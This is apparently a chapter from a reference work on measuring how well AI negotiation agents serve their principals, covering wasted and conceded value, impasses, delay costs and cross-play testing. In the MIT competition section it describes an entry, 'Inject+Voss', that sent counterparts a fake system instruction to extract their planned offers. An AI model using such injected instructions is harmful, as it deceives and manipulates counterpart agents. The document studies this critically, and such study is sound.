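The size of the price steps also matters a little. If the firms could set the price to the nearest $1,000, a 55/25 deal would be available, and the compromise would have 30 points of waste and 10 of concession.

All the trouble with units goes away if price can take any value, however high or low. The buyer can then always have whatever part of the 80 points the supplier does not get:

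```
F(c)           = 80 − c
wasted value   = 80 − (u + c)
conceded value = c
```

Waste is now the missing joint surplus, which is 30 for each of the three price-only deals, and concession is the supplier's surplus. This split between waste and concession is more reliable when the parties can transfer money to each other more freely.

### Does it escape the bias of joint measures?

Clyman's result that no joint measure is neutral about division in every setting applies to wasted value too. Suppose the firms have agreed on middle delivery and prompt payment, at a price that gives the buyer 10 and the supplier 55. The buyer could have had 20 with the supplier no worse off, so the deal wastes 10. If the buyer's representative now concedes the last step on price, the buyer gets 0 and the supplier gets 65. This deal wastes nothing because it is on the frontier, even though it leaves the buyer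 with nothing. Training a representative only to minimize wasted value would therefore reward that concession.

Reporting both parts exposes the problem, because conceded value rises from 45 to 65 and the total shortfall from 55 to 65. This doesn't refute Clyman, however. The total avoids rewarding a representative for sacrificing the principal only because it depends solely on the principal's surplus, which makes it a one-sided measure rather than a joint one. It seems best to rank or train representatives on the principal's surplus and use the two parts to find out what went wrong.

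### Why 65 is a limit and not a target

If the buyer took the full 65 points, the supplier would be exactly as well off as if it had gone to another customer. It would gain nothing by signing, and a small misjudgment of its reservation value would leave the buyer without a deal. Unlike the scorer, the representative doesn't know that value.

Treating every conceded point as a mistake creates a further problem if both firms use AI representatives, because at least one of them must fail even if neither wastes any value. The payoff table is symmetrical, so the supplier's limit is also 65, and the two firms can't get 130 points from a purchase that yields at most 80. In the even trade each side concedes 25, and in the firm trade the buyer concedes 5 and the supplier 45. The two firms' conceded values add up to 50 in all five deals with a joint surplus of 80.

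A conceded value of 25 therefore does not by itself show that the representative negotiated badly. The representative may have been unable to concede less, depending partly on how far the counterpart was willing to go, or the principal may not have wanted it to.

### How often AI models reach the frontier

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark that provides some evidence on both wasted value and how value is divided. It has 160 tasks, covering online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental with 40 tasks each. The tasks range from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. Besides price, the agents negotiate terms such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length, and they get product images as well as text.

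Each agent knows its own reservation price (its limit on price) and how much money each term is worth to it, but not the other side's figures. In every round, it first writes a private note that estimates the counterpart's reservation price, guesses at the counterpart's tactics and sets out a plan. It then sends a message and a complete proposed contract. The agents have up to 20 rounds to reach a deal, which they do by proposing identical contracts. The deal counts as valid if neither side is worse off than with no deal. The same model plays both buyer and seller.

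Price in AgenticPay only moves money between the parties, so the simple version of the split applies in the tasks with one buyer and one seller. Waste is the maximum joint surplus minus the deal's joint surplus. Over all the tasks, the five models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 57% to 67% of the maximum joint surplus in their agreements, wasting the other 33% to 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best. The agents rarely ran out of time. At most 8.2% of any model's negotiations timed out, and the average negotiation lasted between 3.2 and 6.6 rounds. Each extra round would have reduced the score for a successful deal by only 1%, so the agents could have spent another round or two looking for trades with little loss of score.

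Liu and colleagues counted a deal as close to the frontier if its joint surplus was within about 5% of the maximum. Few deals met this criterion. They then asked how many of those deals were also balanced, meaning that the product of the two sides' surpluses, each divided by the maximum joint surplus, was at least 0.20. In a balanced deal exactly on the frontier, each side gets at least about 28% of the value.

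| Model | Deals near the frontier | Near the frontier and balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 8.1% |

Claude's deals reached the frontier more often, but about 60% of its frontier deals were lopsided, compared with about 44% of GPT-5.4's. No model had more than 8.9% in the last column. If each task produced about one agreement, these percentages represent roughly a dozen balanced deals per model, which is too few to draw conclusions from the gap between 8.5% and 8.1%.

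The frontier rates probably understate how well the agents negotiated terms in the larger markets, which make up 120 of the 160 tasks. In those markets, the maximum is the joint surplus of the best possible buyer-seller pair. A poorly matched buyer and seller can therefore agree on the best terms available to them and still miss the frontier because they dealt with the wrong partner. Average scores were also lower in these markets, although the models already did poorly with one buyer and one seller.

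Liu and colleagues conclude that models have learned to negotiate but not to create value through trades. The amount of unused surplus supports this conclusion, at least for models current in spring 2026. One possible reason is that the agents may not have regularly estimated which terms the counterpart cares about most, which they would need to do to find trades. Their private notes, as Liu and colleagues describe them, include an estimate of the counterpart's reservation price, but this mainly helps with claiming value.

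### A balanced deal is not the same as good service

AgenticPay's main measure, GlobalScore, rewards deals that are both efficient and equal. Its quality term is four times the product described above, so it reaches 1 only when the parties get the whole surplus and divide it equally. The benchmark also has a BuyerScore and a SellerScore, which replace that term with one side's surplus as a fraction of the maximum. A deal in the first round earns 20 points for being a deal at all and up to 80 for its quality. Applied to the purchase, the formulas give:

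| Deal | Surplus (buyer/supplier) | GlobalScore | BuyerScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even trade | 40/40 | 100 | 60 |
| Firm trade | 60/20 | 80 | 80 |
| Giveaway | 20/60 | 80 | 40 |
| Compromise | 25/25 | 51 | 45 |
| Hard bargain | 35/15 | 46 | 55 |
| Price sweep | 45/5 | 31 | 65 |

GlobalScore is the same for the firm trade and the giveaway, and it falls as the buyer's representative pushes from the compromise to the price sweep. BuyerScore ranks the deals as the buyer would. So the benchmark has the right score for a principal, but that score is hard to interpret when one model plays both sides. When Gemini bargained with itself, it averaged 45.6 as buyer and 37.8 as seller. The difference might mean that the buyer's role was easier in these tasks or that Gemini plays it better, but it doesn't show how well Gemini would protect a buyer against a different negotiator.

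The same is true of lopsided deals. When a model reaches one against a copy of itself, one copy has made something like the firm trade and the other something like the giveaway. Counting the deal as unbalanced is correct, but the count doesn't show whether the model tends to win or lose such deals.

By Liu and colleagues' standard, the firm trade would itself be unbalanced, since the supplier gets only 25% of the value. They call efficiency and fairness "two independent failure modes". Someone running a marketplace could reasonably worry about a high rate of lopsided deals, because they need both buyers and sellers to come back. But a buyer who asked its representative for the best available price would not consider the firm trade a failure of any kind.

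A representative can also concede things that the payoff table doesn't list. Liu and colleagues ran a small test in which a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition in the accompanying text, such as a right to refunds for a century. A scorer who looked only at the contract's price and listed terms would have rated this an excellent deal for the seller. Both models tested as sellers, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, consistently spotted and refused these conditions. This is encouraging, but the conditions were blatant and the buyer did not adapt its approach.

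### When the principal wanted the concession

Suppose two buyers each get the even trade, which gives both representatives a conceded value of 25. The first buyer told its representative to get as much as it could, and got 20 points less than the firm trade would have given it. That buyer has reason to complain if the supplier would have accepted the firm trade. The second buyer told its representative to divide the gains equally, and got what it asked for.

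The scorer can take the instruction into account by asking how much surplus the principal was willing to let the counterpart have. Call that amount a. If the counterpart got more than a, the conceded value splits again:

```
authorized concession   = F(0) − F(a)
unauthorized concession = F(a) − F(c)
```

If the buyer wanted an equal division of the 80 points, a is 40. The buyer then authorized 25 of the 45 points of conceded value in the giveaway, but not the other 20. The compromise gives the supplier only 25 points, so the buyer authorized all the value conceded in it. The compromise still wastes 25 points, and the buyer's wish for an equal division does not justify this waste, because the even trade also divides the points equally and gives each firm 15 more.

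A principal may also want to concede for the sake of a lasting relationship, but in this case it expects something back. Suppose a supplier with a surplus of at least 40 would reserve capacity for the buyer during next year's shortage, at no cost to itself, and the buyer values this at 25 points. The even trade is then worth 40 + 25 = 65 to the buyer, more than the firm trade's 60. If the scorer adds the reserved capacity to the payoff table and recalculates F, the even trade has no conceded value, and the firm trade now wastes 5 points. The giveaway would still have a conceded value of 20, since the supplier would have reserved the capacity for a surplus of 40. The relationship can therefore justify conceding only as much as is needed to secure the benefit.

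In both cases the principal has to settle the matter before the talks, because almost any giveaway can be defended afterwards as an investment in goodwill. Few principals will state a number, but they can say how they want their representative to behave. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which AI agents traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees, its model Claude first interviewed each participant. The prices and negotiating style they chose became their agent's instructions. Someone who asks for a friendly approach has presumably authorized some concession, though a scorer would have to guess how much.

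A representative may also concede for reasons unrelated to its instructions. Albayaydh and Zhao list premature concession among the shortcomings of AI agents and suggest training as a possible but unproven cause. Developers train models on people's judgments of their answers, and people tend to favor agreeable ones. A model trained this way may give in to a counterpart whether or not this helps its principal. Their efficiency ratio would not show this loss, since a needless concession on price leaves the ratio unchanged.

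A tester could check whether a representative concedes value because of its instructions or by default by running the same task with two different instructions. If the representative concedes 25 points when told to be fair and 5 when told to get the most it can, it is responding to its principal. If it concedes 25 both times, it is ignoring the difference in instructions, even though a principal who wanted a fair deal would have no complaint about the result.

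Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) made a comparison of this kind using real people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly to Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others' agents. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article on the work, there were 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better for their principals by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, with the more powerful Opus improved the result by about 0.12, six times as much.

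Cooperative agents thus did slightly worse for their principals. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* notes that these agents sometimes accepted a book their principal liked less so that every participant would get one. A participant who had agreed to that instruction would have authorized the loss. The 0.02 only approximates the loss from cooperating, though, because ruthless and cooperative agents traded in the same market and the ruthless ones may have gained at the others' expense. If all the agents had cooperated, the loss could have been smaller. An agent also has much less to concede in a book swap than in the purchase, because a swap has no price to negotiate.

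In Project Swap, the model had a larger effect than the instructions, so most of the difference between a considerate agent on Haiku and a ruthless one on Opus would probably have come from the model. A scorer who attributes a weak representative's whole shortfall to its instructions to be considerate may therefore overstate their effect.

### When the developer sets the limit

So far the principal has decided what to concede. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent clients in negotiations while respecting a fair outcome. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as learning how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Realtid adds that Anthropic declined to comment. The report is therefore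 weaker evidence than the experiments, which Anthropic published itself.

According to NDTV Profit's account of the report, Anthropic is considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. If such norms require an agent to leave the counterpart a reasonable deal, the developer has authorized a concession that reduces the principal's share. Lawyers are an imperfect model for such an agent because they generally can't settle a case without the client's consent, and professional rules in the United States require them to be honest with the other side but not to reach a result that is fair to it. A ban on lying limits how a representative may claim value, but not how much.

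The most a buyer could lose under a norm about results is easy to calculate when the payoffs are known. A rule that the supplier must get at least 20 points lowers the buyer's maximum from 65 to 60. A minimum of 30 lowers it to 50, and a minimum of 40 lowers it to 40. The buyer may lose nothing, since many suppliers would have insisted on that much anyway. The buyer could also gain if the supplier's representative follows the same rule. A minimum of 20 for each side would protect the buyer from the 0/65 deal, and the buyer would give up at most 5 points. That protection disappears if the supplier uses a representative from a developer with no such rule.

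Another idea in the report is a digitally signed document that verifies the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. The document would give a scorer a record of what the principal authorized. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its principal during the talks, which could cover what the document leaves open. The counterpart should not see the whole document, because a supplier that learned the buyer would let it have 40 points would have little reason to accept 20.

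## Failed talks, late deals and losing deals

A buyer's representative that insists on the firm trade (60/20) may find that the supplier walks away, even though the supplier would gain 20 points by signing. Researchers call talks that end without a deal an impasse, and impasses are common. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, surveyed people about their most recent negotiations and found that 29% had ended in impasse. They also cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in impasse. How a scorer treats impasses can decide which of two representatives looks better.

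### Averaging over negotiations or over deals

Suppose one representative always holds out for the firm trade. It gets that trade in half its negotiations and reaches an impasse in the other half. A second representative offers the even trade (40/40) and gets it 95% of the time.

| Representative | Deal rate | Buyer's surplus per deal | Buyer's surplus per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out for the firm trade | 50% | 60 | 30 |
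| Offers the even trade | 95% | 40 | 38 |

The first representative has the higher average over deals, but the second has the higher average over all negotiations. The buyer should care about the last column, because failed talks affect the buyer too. The first representative would need a deal rate above 38/60, or 63%, to be the better choice.

The last column counts an impasse as zero surplus because the buyer still gets its reservation value of 20 points. A scorer who uses total points instead of surplus has to enter those 20 points for each impasse. The averages are then 50 and 58, still 8 points apart. Entering zero would give 40 and 57, more than doubling the gap.

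An impasse can also be split into wasted and conceded value. The supplier gets nothing beyond its reservation value, so the representative has conceded nothing and wasted the full 65 points. Averaged over all negotiations, the first representative wastes 32.5 points and concedes 2.5, while the second wastes 3.25 and concedes 23.75. If only deals are counted, neither appears to waste anything.

Tripp and Sondak also warned, in the article discussed earlier, that ignoring impasse rates can bias a study's results. The representative's behavior affects which talks end in a deal, so the completed deals are a selected sample. Suppose half of all suppliers would accept a surplus of 20 and the other half insist on 40. A third representative gets the firm trade from the first group and the even trade from the second, averaging 50 points. It does at least as well as the first representative with every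 supplier, but an average over deals ranks it lower, at 50 against 60, because it also reached agreements with the difficult half.

### Why hard bargaining produces impasses

This bias matters more because the tactics that raise a negotiator's surplus per deal also cause impasses. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) tested this in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*. Participants bargained over a fixed amount with a confederate of the experimenters, who followed a set pattern of concessions. Small concessions made an impasse more likely.

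Talks with a stingy negotiator could fail because the other side gets less, or because the negotiator breaks the social rule that people should repay a concession with a concession. Mertes and colleagues varied the pattern of concessions to separate these explanations, and found that the smaller amount conceded was responsible. Participants who received small concessions became angry and concluded that the other person didn't really want a deal, which helped explain the failures. Three earlier experiments had given mixed results, but they had only 16 to 24 people in each condition and let participants exchange only numbers.

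Since all of this concerns human counterparts, it leaves open whether an AI counterpart would also walk away.

### The MIT competition

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues ran an online competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that participants came from more than 40 countries and their agents held over 180,000 negotiations. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions.

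The organizers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value it created jointly with its counterpart, the impression it left on the counterpart, and how few messages it needed. In the negotiation over the price of a chair, an impasse counted as zero. In the employment and rental contract cases, which had several issues, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 for an impasse, which works like a reservation value. About 31% of the employment talks and 37% of the rental talks ended without a deal.

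To study negotiating style, the organizers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). They estimated how an agent's points varied with each rating. The table shows their estimates for an agent rated 50 higher on warmth than another with the same dominance rating.

| Case | Change in points, all negotiations | Change in points, completed deals only |
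|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | +112 | −33 |
| Rental contract | +226 | −90 |

The sign changes because warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one. An analyst who looked only at completed deals would advise a principal to choose a colder agent, which would on average earn the principal fewer points. But warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in points, so an agent's warmth is a poor predictor of how any one negotiation will go. The organizers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

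One extreme agent, called "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value as well as to reach deals. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. A representative that looks effective against desperate suppliers could therefore fail against suppliers with other customers.

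### When value creation is mostly a deal rate

Counting impasses can hide something too. The agents' average joint score in the employment case ranged from 2,457 to 3,772 points, and the organizers treat this spread as evidence that some agents were much better at integrative bargaining. But the completed employment deals were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, with little variation, while an impasse was worth 1,000. An agent's average joint score should then be roughly:

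```
average joint score = deal rate × 4,290 + (1 − deal rate) × 1,000
```

Agents' deal rates in this case ranged from 44% to 84%. Putting those two rates into the formula gives 2,448 and 3,764, almost exactly the ends of the observed range. The formula fits the rental case nearly as well. Agents that scored high on value creation seem mainly to have agreed more often, rather than found better trades.

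The estimates for warmth fit this explanation. Across all employment talks, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with 338 more points of joint value. Across completed deals only, the difference was 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reaching a deal creates value, so the joint score is a fair summary of how much value the agents produced. But it is a poor guide to the cause of a low score, and a developer would need to know whether to work on finding trades or on keeping counterparts negotiating. The average over completed deals is useful for this if it is reported with the deal rate.

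The impression criterion also favors agents that reach deals, because counterparts rated agents much higher after a deal than after an impasse, and ratings after a deal hardly varied. An overall ranking that adds up such criteria rewards agreement several times. It can also lower the position of an agent that does well for its principal. An entry called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts a fake system instruction that asked for their planned offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It was among the best at claiming value, but counterparts' impressions of it were in the bottom 12%, which kept it from winning overall. Few principals would want a representative that obtains information by deception, but a scorer should penalize the deception directly, because a representative that is merely firm may also leave a bad impression.

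### An early case of learning to bargain too hard

Developers can produce this kind of failure through training alone. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to divide a set of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both sides got zero if they failed to agree. The first version learned to imitate human conversations. The second practised against the first, learned from its own score, and planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue.

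Against the imitator, the second version did extremely well, with an average of 8.3 points and a deal in 94% of talks. Against people, its results were different:

| Agent | Points per deal | Deal rate | Points per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 6.2 | 77% | 4.7 |
| Trained for its own score | 8.0 | 57% | 4.6 |

Training raised the average score by almost 2 points per deal, but did not raise the average across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. The practice partner was the problem, because it tolerated hard bargaining that people would not accept. The reward was sound, since it counted an impasse as zero during training. Scoring impasses correctly therefore helps only if the counterparts in training or testing walk away about as readily as real ones do. These systems are very simple by current standards, but a developer who trains a modern agent against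 an overly patient model could make the same mistake.

### Why a high deal rate can be a bad sign

Scoring representatives by how often they reach a deal, to discourage impasses, rewards them for accepting any deal. The worst possible deal for the buyer, with the highest price, slow delivery and prompt payment, would count as a success even though it gives the buyer no points and a surplus of −20.

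Suppose a representative reaches the even trade in 80% of its talks and accepts the worst deal in the rest. Its deal rate is 100% and its average surplus is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 = 28. If it walked away from the bad deals instead, its deal rate would fall to 80% and its average surplus would rise to 32. The scorer has to keep the −20, because treating losing deals as invalid and entering zero would give both versions 32 and hide the money the first version loses for its principal.

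People also accept losing deals. Mertes and colleagues cite research in which even experienced negotiators often preferred an economically inferior agreement to an impasse, partly because agreement appealed to them and partly because they disliked failing.

A rejected offer is not evidence of bad negotiating either. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially built Bayesian agents, which revise their estimates of the other players as they learn more, in the same multiplayer bargaining games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected, yet they earned the highest surplus. Scoring agents by how often others accept their proposals would have penalized the most successful ones. A rejected proposal does less harm than an impasse, though, because the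 agent can usually make another one.

### When there is nothing to agree on

Sometimes every possible deal leaves at least one side worse off than no deal. Suppose each firm in the purchase could get 65 points elsewhere instead of 20. Together they would need 130 points to be as well off as without a deal, but no deal is worth more than 120 in total, so the right result is an impasse. The even trade would give each firm 60 points, 5 fewer than it could get elsewhere. A measure that divides total points by the largest possible total would still give that trade 100%, because no other deal has a higher total.

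Normalized joint surplus is undefined in such a task because its denominator, the largest joint surplus available, is zero, which the firms get by not dealing. The simplest solution is to report two rates: how often the representative reaches a deal when an acceptable one exists, and how often it walks away when none does. A representative that always agrees would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

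Tests borrowed from research on people may not include such cases. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 uses of words that suggest agreement but only 232 of words that suggest an impasse, even though their search list had more impasse words. In one popular exercise, the parties share $18 million if they agree, while in an impasse the seller loses six months and the buyer loses $12.5 million. Many exercises also have a much wider range of acceptable deals than, for instance, car purchases do. The purchase in this reference has the same flaw, since both firms could accept 35 of its 45 deals. A representative could pass many such tests without having to recognize a deal it should refuse.

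One or both sides may want an impasse even where acceptable deals exist. When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their latest impasse, 17% said that both sides had preferred it and 39% said that one side had. For example, a company might refuse a slightly profitable deal to show other suppliers that it is tough. A principal with such a motive should include the value of its reputation in its reservation value before the talks begin.

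Mertes and colleagues object to scoring an impasse as the worst kind of agreement, because without an agreement nothing is exchanged, so neither side gains or loses from an exchange. Scoring by surplus largely meets this objection, because an impasse scores zero, below every deal that benefits the principal and above every deal that harms it. A representative needs to know its walkaway threshold to tell these two kinds of deal apart. NegoMate, the agent that won the MIT competition overall, had instructions to work out this threshold before each negotiation.

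### Charging for delay

An impasse is worth zero only if the talks cost nothing. Suppose the buyer's machines stand idle during the negotiation, which costs $3,000, or 3 points, a week. The firm trade after eight weeks is then worth 60 − 24 = 36 points, less than the 37 points for the even trade after one week. An impasse after eight weeks is worth −24 points, because the buyer could have gone to the other supplier on the first day.

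For some principals, delay reduces the value of the whole result by a percentage instead. The scorer should then apply the reduction to everything the principal gets, including its reservation value if the talks fail. With u for the surplus before any charge for delay, r for the reservation value, t for the number of weeks, k for a fixed weekly cost and d for the fraction of value that remains after each week:

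```
fixed cost per week:       score = u − k × t
percentage loss per week:  score = dᵗ × (r + u) − r
```

With a loss of 5% a week, d is 0.95. After eight weeks, the firm trade's 80 points are worth 53, for a score of 33, and an impasse scores about −7. A scorer who reduced only the surplus would give the firm trade 40 and the impasse 0, so a representative could prolong hopeless talks indefinitely without losing points.

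The penalty for a late deal should reflect how much the delay hurts the principal. The MIT competition counted messages, which is easy, but the count may have little to do with that harm. Two AI agents can exchange ten more messages in about a minute, and a buyer would gladly wait that long for a better price. But a single message that needs a manager's approval could take a week.

### Value lost after signing

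The surplus in a payoff table depends on both parties doing what they promised. Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that a poor agreement can be worse than none, because the contract may be unstable, one side may sabotage it, or the parties may end up in court. Hard bargaining could increase these risks. Mertes and colleagues found anger in people who received small concessions. That anger might also affect how well people carry out a contract, though the experiment measured only whether they agreed.

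A supplier with a worse deal also has less financial reason to keep its promises. Delivering slowly after promising fast delivery saves the supplier 10 points in either the firm trade or the even trade. If the buyer responds by cancelling the contract, the supplier loses a surplus of 20 points in the firm trade and 40 in the even trade.

The firm trade may still be the better choice for the buyer. It starts out 20 points ahead of the even trade, and the buyer would lose 40 points from slow delivery, so the firm trade is better unless it raises the chance of slow delivery by more than 50 percentage points. The argument against moving from the firm trade to the 65/0 deal is much stronger. The buyer would gain only 5 points, so an increase of 12.5 percentage points in the chance of slow delivery would cancel the gain.

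A supplier's representative might even agree to the lowest price, fast delivery and late payment. If carried out, this deal would give the buyer a surplus of 70, the highest of the 45 deals, but the supplier would lose 20 points. Unless the buyer can enforce the contract cheaply, it should expect the supplier to try to get out of the deal. A score calculated at signing would still rank this deal first for the buyer. To avoid that, a test could add a delivery stage, in which the supplier's agent decides when to ship the parts and the buyer's score depends on when they arrive.

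## Telling the representative's contribution from the counterpart's

A buyer's representative can offer prompt payment in return for fast delivery, but the trade happens only if the supplier's side accepts. Both sides produce the joint surplus, so a single result can't show which deserves the credit or blame.

Suppose two representatives buy the machine parts from two kinds of supplier. Open suppliers answer questions about their priorities, and closed ones talk only about price. The joint surpluses are:

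| | Open supplier | Closed supplier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative 1 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Representative 2 | 65 | 50 | 57.5 |

With an open supplier, representative 1 finds the full trade of delivery time for payment date. Representative 2 gets fast delivery by conceding on price and never asks about the payment date. With a closed supplier, both leave delivery and payment at their middle levels. Representative 1 is therefore better with open suppliers and equally good with closed ones. But if representative 1 met only closed suppliers and representative 2 met only open ones, they would score 50 and 65, and representative 2 would look 15 points better. If each kept meeting the same kind of supplier, a thousand more talks would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

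Outside a test, representatives and counterparts are rarely matched at random. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) lists five ways in which both parties' traits affect a negotiation, and one is that negotiators select each other. A company may also give its best representative the most difficult suppliers, and its records could then show that representative doing worse than weaker ones.

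### Playing every pairing

The most direct remedy is for every representative to meet every counterpart, as in the final round of the MIT competition. Agents that can negotiate for either side should play each pairing twice with the roles swapped, so that an agent doesn't get credit for having the easier role. The social relations model, a method from research on human interaction, then splits each result into four parts:

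```
result of A with B = overall mean
                   + A's own effect
                   + B's partner effect
                   + pair effect
```

A's own effect is A's average result across all partners minus the overall mean. B's partner effect is the average result of the agents that negotiate with B, minus the same mean. The pair effect is what remains of A's result with B after subtracting the overall mean and both of these effects.

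In the table above, the overall mean joint surplus is 61.25. The representatives' own effects are +3.75 for representative 1 and −3.75 for representative 2, and the suppliers' partner effects are +11.25 for open and −11.25 for closed. Adding the mean and the two effects for representative 1 with an open supplier gives an expected joint surplus of 76.25. The actual figure is 80, so the pair effect is 3.75. On average, replacing a closed supplier with an open one adds 22.5 points, while replacing representative 2 with representative 1 adds only 7.5.

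The model can also separate creating value from claiming it when applied to each side's own surplus. If an agent's principals get 10 points more than average and its counterparts get 10 points less, the agent is only claiming value. If both get 10 points more, the agent adds an average of 20 points to the joint surplus across its negotiations. An agent's contribution to value creation is therefore the sum of its own effect and its partner effect.

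Studies of people disagree about how much depends on the individual. According to *individual differences in negotiation*, a page from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, individual differences accounted for 49% of the variance in a study by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and her colleagues. A later experiment by Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), reported in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins because the same two people remember their earlier talks and can't negotiate repeatedly as if for the first time. While one twin negotiated with a series of counterparts, the other went through the same series elsewhere with those counterparts' twins. Pair effects explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For the negotiators' feelings about the talks, individual differences explained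 more than twice as much as pair effects.

The twins bargained over a fixed amount, so their results concern only claiming value. Neither finding shows how much of a negotiator's ability to create value carries over from one partner to the next.

Unlike a person, an AI agent can have its memory erased after each negotiation, so a tester can run the same pairing a hundred times. Repetition is necessary because a single negotiation can't separate a pair effect from luck, but it is expensive. If each of ten agents plays both roles against every other, there are 90 pairings, and repeating each one 50 times would take 4,500 negotiations for one task.

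### A model against its copy

Many developers avoid this cost by having a model negotiate with a copy of itself, which is called mirror-play. The result is hard to interpret, as it is with AgenticPay.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides enough data to compare mirror-play with cross-play. It reports 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the task, a seller produces goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. Average demand is either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree.

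The order quantity determines the size of the joint surplus, and the payment only divides it. The surplus is greatest when the order equals average demand. If demand follows a normal distribution with Liang and Xu's standard deviation of 10 units, the maximum surplus is about $2,161 for a buyer with high demand and $961 for one with low demand. An uninformed seller might reasonably propose 60 units, but that would reduce the surplus by about $366 in either case. The parties can create the full value only if the contract reflects the buyer's private information.

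In 2,160 of the talks, each model negotiated with a copy of itself, a setup called mirror-play. The buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. It was 91.4% for Qwen3-Max, the most capable Qwen model in the study. Qwen3-Max could be an excellent buyer or a terrible seller, and mirror-play can't distinguish the two.

Another 1,440 talks paired the three companies' flagship models with each other in both roles. The next table combines the results of these talks with the mirror-play results, which are on the diagonal. The 59.1% for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from Liang and Xu's other figures.

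| Buyer's share when | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max buys | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max is the best buyer but the worst seller. As a buyer, it gets the largest share from each of the three sellers, though its lead over Gemini-3-Pro is only 5 points when GPT-5.2 is the seller. As a seller, it gives up more to every buyer than the other sellers do.

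Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings. This is true when both roles are combined, but their averages could mislead a firm that only buys. Without the mirror-play talks, Gemini averages 66.7% as a buyer and Qwen about 60%, but Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen, by far the softest seller, while Qwen's does not. Comparing these averages is the same mistake as comparing one representative's talks with open suppliers to another's talks with closed ones.

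Liang and Xu also conclude that a model's bargaining advantage is relational, not intrinsic. A model's share does depend on its counterpart, but fitting the social relations model to the nine averages in the table gives no pair effect larger than 3 percentage points. Each model's strength as a buyer and how much it concedes as a seller predict the averages almost exactly, so there is little sign of effects specific to particular pairings. The twins gave the opposite result, though three models in one task are too few to show that AI agents differ from people in this respect.

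Mirror-play also hid a weakness in value creation. Qwen3-Max and its copy captured 98.7% of the possible joint surplus, but the share was only 91.9% when Qwen sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro. The share was over 98% when either of those models sold to Qwen, so the weakness was in Qwen's selling, and it disappeared only when the buyer was Qwen's copy. A model may do well with a copy because the two make the same assumptions, an advantage it would not have with a real supplier.

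### An equilibrium as the yardstick

Cross-play ranks agents against each other, so the best agent in a weak group still ranks first. To judge agents against a fixed standard, Liang and Xu calculated how two rational parties would negotiate. Their standard is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can against the other's strategy and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability as offers arrive.

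Such a calculation needs a cost of delay, because without one the division of the surplus between patient parties is undetermined. The prompts therefore included a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 for each side (the fraction of its profit that remains after each extra round), and both agents saw both figures. In equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer reveals its demand and gets an immediate agreement. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. These talks last 1.25 rounds on average and capture almost all of the surplus.

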